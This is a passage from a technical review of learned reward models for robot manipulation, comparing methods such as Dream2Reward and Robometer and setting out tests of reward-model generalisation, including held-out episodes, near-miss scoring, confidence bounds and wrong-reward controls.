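On 400 recordings of four real tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that Dream2Reward separated successes from failures slightly better than Robometer, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Robo-Dopamine scored 0.41. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because all 200 human demonstrations were successes and 166 of the 200 policy rollouts were failures. Without using any information about the task, a model that gave every human demonstration the same high score and every policy rollout the same low score would reach (200 + 17)/234 = 0.93, with ties counted as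 half.

The policy results don't have this flaw. Zhang and colleagues labelled 50 demonstrations and 50 rollouts per task with each reward model, then trained policies offline. Over 200 trials, success was 34.5% with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 17% with behaviour cloning. Dream2Reward clearly beat behaviour cloning. Its 13-trial lead over Robometer could be chance, although it was ahead on all four tasks.

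A model can therefore penalise failures it has never trained on, but this one learned what success looks like from two large collections of human and robot recordings, not from a few episodes. With only five demonstrations, it would presumably predict poorly for a new layout and might then treat every correct movement as a deviation. It also can't learn from successes alone which deviations matter. Taking a different route around the bowl and brushing against the bowl both depart from the prediction, and only a person can say that the different route is harmless.

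### Learning from the policy's own attempts

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no expert episodes. Its reward model estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed, given the frames so far. The model learns from a policy's own successful and failed attempts, each labeled only with whether it succeeded. At the last frame, the training target is that label. At any earlier frame, the target is what a slowly updated copy of the model predicts one step later, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to the start of the episode.

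Under this scheme, the model can learn from near misses how often a flawed state leads to success, which demonstrations can't show. If attempts in which the gripper holds the cube by one edge succeed only 30% of the time, frames with that grip should score about 0.3. The scheme also avoids the kind of false negatives that occur in adversarial imitation, because successful attempts are labeled as successes.

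Wu and colleagues collected 1,600 attempts on each of two simulated benchmarks. On LIBERO, a set of household manipulation tasks, training with the learned reward raised success by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the group of tasks. On the longest tasks, the learned reward raised success by 10.8 points, while a reward for success alone lowered it by 1.4 and Robometer's scores lowered it by 13.8.

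Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on 400 demonstrations and 452 synthetic failures, which they made by adding random errors to the demonstrated actions and running the result in the simulator. At separating successes from failures, the fine-tuned Robometer reached a rank correlation of 0.85 on LIBERO and 0.65 on Meta-World, while their own model reached 0.98 and 0.94. Their model was also better at lowering its score when a demonstration ran backwards, even though Robometer's training recipe includes rewound clips and theirs does not.

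But their model had two advantages. It learned from more episodes, and the test episodes came from the same policies as its training episodes, so it had already trained on the kinds of mistake those policies make. In practice, a laboratory would want the second advantage, because its reward model will have to score the failures of the policy it plans to improve. That advantage may not last, since the mistakes change as the policy improves. On real robots, Wu and colleagues kept retraining the reward model on new attempts, which raised overall success by 8 to 12 points more than a fixed reward model trained on the same data.

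"Demonstration-free" describes only the reward model. The policies that produced the attempts had learned from demonstrations, and they had to succeed fairly often for the labels to be useful. About 56% of the LIBERO attempts succeeded. A policy cloned from five demonstrations might succeed so rarely that nearly every attempt would be labeled a failure.

The method also softens some labels in a way that could be risky for precise tasks. A failed attempt that closely resembles successful ones gets a final target above 0, because it may have run out of time. That is reasonable when a robot was about to put the bowl on the plate, but when a memory module looks seated and isn't, it would teach the reward model to give credit for a mistake it needs to catch.

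## Testing the reward model before relying on it

A reward model can have a low training loss whether it has learned to recognise a lifted cube or has only memorised the five training recordings. Tests on new episodes can reveal the difference, and so can training a policy on the model's scores. These five tests are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so most bad models should fail before anyone has to run a robot.

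| Test | Error it exposes | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Score whole expert episodes kept out of training | Memorised recordings | Training demonstrations score near 1 and held-out ones near 0 |
| Score successes, failures and near misses separately | Scores that are too high | Near misses score like successes |
| Retrain without augmentation, with all else fixed | A benefit wrongly credited to augmentation, or a distortion that hides useful detail | Held-out scores stay the same, or near misses stand out better without augmentation |
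| Change one irrelevant feature at a time | Spurious cues | The score changes with the gripper's colour |
| Train a fresh policy and count true successes | Errors in states that only a learning agent reaches | The learned reward rises and true success doesn't |

### Holding out whole episodes

As the blue-cube example showed, the split has to be by episode, not by frame. If the demonstrations come from several sessions, holding out a complete session is stricter. An episode used to set the augmentation strength or to decide when to stop training no longer counts as held out.

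The test also needs a pass criterion, set before anyone looks at the scores. For the red-cube task, a held-out success might pass if its average score over the last 100 frames is higher than that of 95% of labelled failures. A fixed threshold such as 0.5 works less well, because a wrong class prior can lower all the scores without changing their order.

Held-out demonstrations can show that a reward model has memorised layouts, as they did in the TRAIL experiments, but not that it relies on a cue shared by all the demonstrations. If the gripper is dark in every demonstration, including the held-out ones, a model that relies on its colour will still pass. A few failures staged in the same session, with the same dark gripper, would expose the problem, because the model would give them high scores.

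### What five passes out of five show

Suppose the model passes a fraction $p$ of all the expert episodes it could meet. The chance that it passes $n$ independent ones in a row is $p^n$. The lowest pass rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/n}$$

For five episodes this gives 0.55, and for ten it gives 0.74.

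| Held-out episodes | Lower bound if all pass | Lower bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – |
| 2 | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |

These are one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of 83.2% for 20 passes out of 20 because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% for error on the lower side. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) describes Clopper–Pearson as the common choice for success rates but a loose one, and develops bounds that need fewer trials.

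So a small test can reveal a bad reward model but can't show that a model is reliable. The model that memorised the blue cube's position would fail on 99.96% of new demonstrations, so even one held-out episode is worth having. But a model that passes five out of five could still fail on almost half of all good episodes.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. If the model rejects all 30 near misses tested, it could still accept nearly 10% of near misses in general.

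These bounds all assume independent episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which uses the same method to certify policies, meets this condition by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every episode. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated when they share a setup or operator, or when the robot runs continuously. Five demonstrations that one person recorded in one afternoon probably support a bound below 55%.

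### Why leave-one-out results are weaker still

A laboratory with only five demonstrations may not want to set any aside for testing. Leave-one-out testing seems to avoid this problem by training five models, each on four demonstrations, and testing each model on the demonstration it was not trained on.

Five passes from this procedure are weaker evidence than five passes by one model on five new episodes. Any two of the models share three of their four training demonstrations, and each test demonstration is also training data for the other four models, so the results aren't independent and the 55% bound doesn't apply.

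Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a classifier with 90 examples and 1,000 features and calculated the usual 90% intervals from ten-fold cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to cover it 90% of the time.

For ordinary linear regression, cross-validation provably estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets of the same kind better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. A laboratory would normally train its final reward model on all five demonstrations, so leave-one-out testing, which trains each model on four, never tests the final one. It also doesn't help detect reliance on a cue that all five demonstrations share, such as a dark gripper, because the held-out demonstration contains the cue too.

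Leave-one-out testing is more useful for choosing between two training methods than for estimating how good either one is. Bates and colleagues cite work showing that the comparison is easier to make with cross-validation than the estimate.

### Test episodes from the stored data

Stored data can supply held-out successes without using up demonstrations. To compare reward models, Konyushkova and colleagues annotated between 59 and 101 unlabelled episodes for each of their four arm tasks. Accuracy was a poor measure because the classes were unbalanced. If most frames are failures, a model that rejects every frame is highly accurate. The validation loss was also biased because it used the same artificial labels as training. The researchers settled on precision, the share of frames classed as successes that are successes, and on two measures that combine precision with the share of successes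 found.

These measures tracked policy returns only loosely. Very high scores reliably meant a good policy, but it was hard to tell in advance which reward model would train the best policy. Offline tests on the real robot arm had the same limitation.

Frame-by-frame labels can also replace many demonstrations. Konyushkova and colleagues trained reward models on 16 to 47 demonstrations in which every frame had a correct label. Policies trained on these rewards did about as well as policies trained with the group's best method without frame labels, which used 181 to 371 demonstrations. They conclude that 200 to 300 demonstrations are enough without frame labels, and that frame labels can compensate when there are only 20 to 50.

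Reward models trained only on the labelled frames sometimes led to policies no better than behaviour cloning. The good results also required training on the unlabelled episodes, with every frame in them treated as a failure.

The saving is also smaller than it looks, because on every task the validation set held more episodes than the labelled training set. Insertion had 101 validation episodes and 16 labelled training episodes. The published curves show the best policy among those whose reward models scored highest on one of the three measures. A laboratory with 20 labelled demonstrations and no validation set shouldn't expect to do as well.

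### Near misses need their own score

A single figure for all failures can hide poor performance on the ones that matter most. On the drawer task described earlier, Robometer separated successes from failures with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. When Luo and colleagues compared successes only with episodes that opened the wrong drawer, the area was 0.54, barely better than guessing.

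The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer, about 17% here. The numbers are 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85. If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer episode above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Two recent evaluations suggest which near misses to collect. The Robometer paper by Liang and colleagues distinguishes irreversible failures such as drops and spills, attempts that stall, and plausible behaviour that violates the instruction. The survey of robot reward models by Liang and colleagues, a different group, includes a benchmark called RRM-Bench-1K, with 1,117 videos of real robots on 52 tasks. It contains four sets of difficult cases, which translate easily to the red-cube task:

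| Difficult case | Example in the benchmark | Version for the red cube |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without its effect | The robot presses a switch that doesn't flip | The gripper closes on air and rises |
| Wrong object or destination | The robot puts an object in the wrong place | The robot lifts the blue cube |
| Success that is later lost | The robot knocks over the shelf it was filling with books | The robot lifts the red cube and drops it |
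| Hidden outcome | The camera view doesn't show enough to judge the task | The arm blocks the view of the red cube |

The benchmark also tests a popular measure, the correlation between a model's score and elapsed time in successful episodes. The next table compares this correlation with how well several models detected when a robot lost progress. A good model would detect most real losses of progress and raise few false alarms.

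| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Real falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only, no video | 1.00 | 0% | – |
| Robometer (4B) | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B) | 0.60 | 52% | 16% |
| VLAC-Cut (30B) | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |

If a reward model is tested by how well its scores correlate with elapsed time, a clock gets a perfect result without using the video. Tian and colleagues also object to this measure because a robot can topple a bowl while moving an object steadily towards its goal. Tests of a model that scores clips should therefore include a clock as a control and episodes in which the robot loses progress.

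How much a bad test result matters depends on how the reward model will be used. RoboReward almost never detected a fall, but the tenth of episodes it scored highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random selection of the same size. It could therefore still be good enough to choose episodes for behaviour cloning. A policy that learns from every frame's reward needs a model that also lowers its score when the cube falls.

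None of the 27 evaluators in the benchmark could signal that the camera view was insufficient. When a view contained no evidence about the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of frames still indicated progress. A small network with one output between 0 and 1 has the same limitation, so its response to a hidden cube needs a separate test.

### Predicting which failures will increase

Luo and colleagues also use near misses to predict what training will do. Suppose training maximises the reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$. The best policy then produces each episode $\tau$ with probability

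$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the episode's reward and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the start. If $\beta$ is large, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all episodes.

Wrong-drawer failures will therefore increase if they outscore the average episode, even if they score lower than successes. Under Robometer, wrong-drawer episodes averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all episodes 0.32. By this rule, both wrong-drawer failures and successes should have increased, and they did.

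To check the reward model, someone labels the outcomes of one batch of 120 to 512 episodes from the starting policy, and the reward model scores the same episodes. This takes far fewer episodes than training, which used 5,040 in one run. The check's predictions held in all nine of the group's studies, and the group made seven of those predictions before training.

The comparison group sometimes has to be narrower. In a stacking task, the starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks mainly replaced right ones and should be compared with them. In one arrangement, the average reward was 0.67 for wrong stacks and 0.55 for right stacks, and training increased the share of episodes with wrong stacks from 20% to 69%.

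This evidence comes from large pretrained reward models and from policies that train in a simulator. A reward model trained on five episodes may give less consistent scores, and a policy that learns from stored data changes differently. The check still seems worth running there, because it needs only episodes that the laboratory has probably already labelled.

### Turning augmentation off

The ablation trains the reward model with and without augmentation, keeping the demonstrations, network, number of updates and random seeds the same. The ORIL paper lacks this comparison. It helps to record held-out scores throughout training, because a model without augmentation may do well early and memorise the demonstrations later.

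If held-out scores drop without augmentation, augmentation was preventing memorisation. If scores are equally high with and without it, it wasn't needed. Equally low scores suggest that the reward model relies on a cue that the distortions don't affect.

Augmentation can also do harm. If the reward model distinguishes near misses from successes better without it, one of the distortions is probably hiding the detail that separates them. Turning the distortions off one at a time should show which one is responsible.

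Five held-out episodes provide slightly more evidence here than in a pass-or-fail test, because each episode can be scored both with and without augmentation. If augmentation made no difference, all five would score higher with it only one time in 32. Extra random seeds show how much the result depends on randomness in training, but they don't increase the number of held-out episodes.

### Changing one irrelevant feature at a time

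For this test, someone repeats a successful episode and changes one thing that shouldn't affect the score. They might dim the lights, tape over the gripper or move the blue cube. Changing several things at once could hide a problem, because one change may raise the score while another lowers it.

The reverse test can be more revealing. It places the blue cube at one of the five memorised positions while the robot stays idle. A model that attends to the red cube scores every frame 0.33, while one that memorised the blue cube's positions scores every frame 0.99. The test requires guessing which cue the model may have learned, but the table of distortions and cues is a reasonable starting point.

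The test also needs a change that *should* affect the score, such as taking the red cube out of the gripper. Otherwise, a model that gives every image the same score would pass.

One way to test a reward model that reads instructions is to change the instruction and keep the video the same. Luo and colleagues changed Robometer's instruction from opening the middle drawer to opening the upper one. It still scored episodes that opened the middle drawer above those that opened the upper one, so it recognised that a drawer was being opened but not which drawer.

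In simulation, the test can use the robot's own episodes. Luo and colleagues took the final state of each episode, returned every object the instruction didn't name to its starting place, and re-rendered the images. The average score of wrong-drawer episodes fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all episodes. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's record of success. Re-rendering the final state without moving the objects didn't help.

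The choice of main camera is also worth testing. In RRM-Bench-1K, using a different camera as the main view changed the predicted direction of progress more often than rerunning the same input did. Rerunning the same input is a useful baseline because some models give slightly different answers each time.

### Training a fresh policy

An agent that learned alongside a reward model can do well even if the reward model is useless for training other agents. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests for this by freezing the learned reward, training a new agent on it from random starting weights, and measuring that agent's performance with the true reward.

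McKinney and colleagues trained their reward models on comparisons between clips, which a program judged using the true reward. On a simulated running task, they gave the original agent between 1 and 8 million steps of practice while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More practice improved the original agent but made the fresh agents worse. The researchers suggest that a well-practised agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model learns little about the poor behaviour that a fresh agent starts with.

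The mechanism is easier to see in a simple grid world where the agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original agent rarely leaves that room, so the data include little from the other room, where the reward network sometimes gives very high scores by accident. Some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original.

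These environments are simple, and the rewards came from comparisons rather than demonstrations. McKinney and colleagues cite one method that learns from demonstrations and produced fresh agents as good as the expert. But the test is hard for adversarial imitation to pass, because once the agent matches the expert, the best discriminator scores every frame 0.5, and a fresh agent can't learn from a constant reward.

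In offline learning, the policy often starts training after the reward model is finished, so it is already fresh. A stricter test is to train with a different learning algorithm. In the comparison by Konyushkova and colleagues, a learned reward looked reliable with critic-regularised regression, but D4PG failed completely with the same reward.

Evaluators should sort failures by type as well as count true successes, because a policy can succeed more often while also making one kind of error more often. Luo and colleagues tested their drawer policies on a physical arm and found that training against Robometer had raised success from 10.8% to 17.5%, but had also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

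### How a policy can succeed with the wrong reward

Offline policies can do well even when the rewards are deliberately wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five learning algorithms. On several datasets, the agents trained on wrong rewards outperformed behaviour cloning, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

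This happens because the usual pessimism of offline learners makes them prefer behaviour that keeps them among recorded states, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct, and because many datasets also reward that behaviour with good results. In a hopping task, for example, the recording stops when the robot falls, so the long episodes are the good ones. An agent that tries to stay within the data therefore learns not to fall.

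The effect disappears when the data lack such a pattern. On a running task where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behaviour cloning. The true rewards also mattered more when the data came from a mixture of policies, because an agent could stay within the data and still behave either well or badly.

On 15 Meta-World manipulation tasks, the two most pessimistic learners generally matched or beat behaviour cloning when trained on wrong rewards. Li and colleagues attribute this to how episodes end in the data. Successful episodes end with a signal that the task is complete, while failures run out of time. Robot recordings often have a similar pattern. In the arm data that Konyushkova and colleagues used, episodes stopped 20 steps after a success and otherwise ran for 400 steps, so length alone could distinguish many successes from failures.

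Yu and colleagues found a related result when they gave all the unlabelled data a reward of zero. On ten simulated tasks with camera images, policies succeeded 67.3% of the time with the zeros, 66.4% with the true rewards, and 60.8% when the unlabelled data was ignored. About 60% of the unlabelled data succeeded at the task, so the zeros were not mostly correct. On data like these, the policy's success rate could not have shown that a reward model was accurate, even if it was perfect.

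On four Meta-World tasks, zeros also beat a learned reward on average:

| Rewards for the unlabelled data | Average success | Closing a door |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data not used | 33.4% | 4.0% |
| Learned reward | 41.0% | 99.3% |
| Zero | 56.4% | 12.3% |
| True reward | 59.4% | 48.3% |

Labelling the extra episodes with zero reward worked better than using the learned reward, and both worked better than leaving the episodes out. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the episodes themselves rather than their rewards, so the improvement over leaving them out is not clear evidence that the learned reward generalised. The exception is closing a door, where the learned reward must have contained something useful.

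Yu and colleagues offer a reason why labeling data with zero reward can work better than using a learned reward. If the lowest possible reward is zero, a zero label can be too low but never too high. A learned reward can err in either direction, and training will push the policy toward the cases where it is too high.

### Controls that make a policy's success informative

Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine control. They measure how much the data help by themselves with

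$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{\max\{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negative}}),\,0\}}$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on each wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 80, the bias is 5. If it earns 10, the bias is 1.1, and a good policy probably needed a good reward.

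A reward model also needs a control that shuffles its scores among the stored frames. Shuffling keeps the scores' average and spread but removes any connection with the task. ORIL's flat rewards are a similar control. They did as well as the trained reward model on Box, so the Box results provide no evidence that the model generalises.

| True reward | Learned reward | Wrong rewards | What it suggests |
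|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy | Good policy | Good policies | The data are doing the work, and the test can't judge the reward model |
| Good policy | Good policy | Poor policies | The learned reward contains useful information |
| Good policy | Poor policy | Any | The learned reward is wrong where this learner needs it |
| Poor policy | Any | Any | The learner or the data may be at fault |

Even the second row shows only that the reward was good enough for that learner and those data. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a reward can be useful without being calibrated, and that a better policy doesn't show that the reward measures progress faithfully. The held-out scores remain the direct evidence of how well the reward model generalises.

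On a physical robot, the comparison takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. By the same calculation, distinguishing 20% from 60% takes about 23 trials per policy. A laboratory that can run only a few dozen trials can tell whether its learned reward is much better than a shuffled one, but not which of two similarly good reward models is better.
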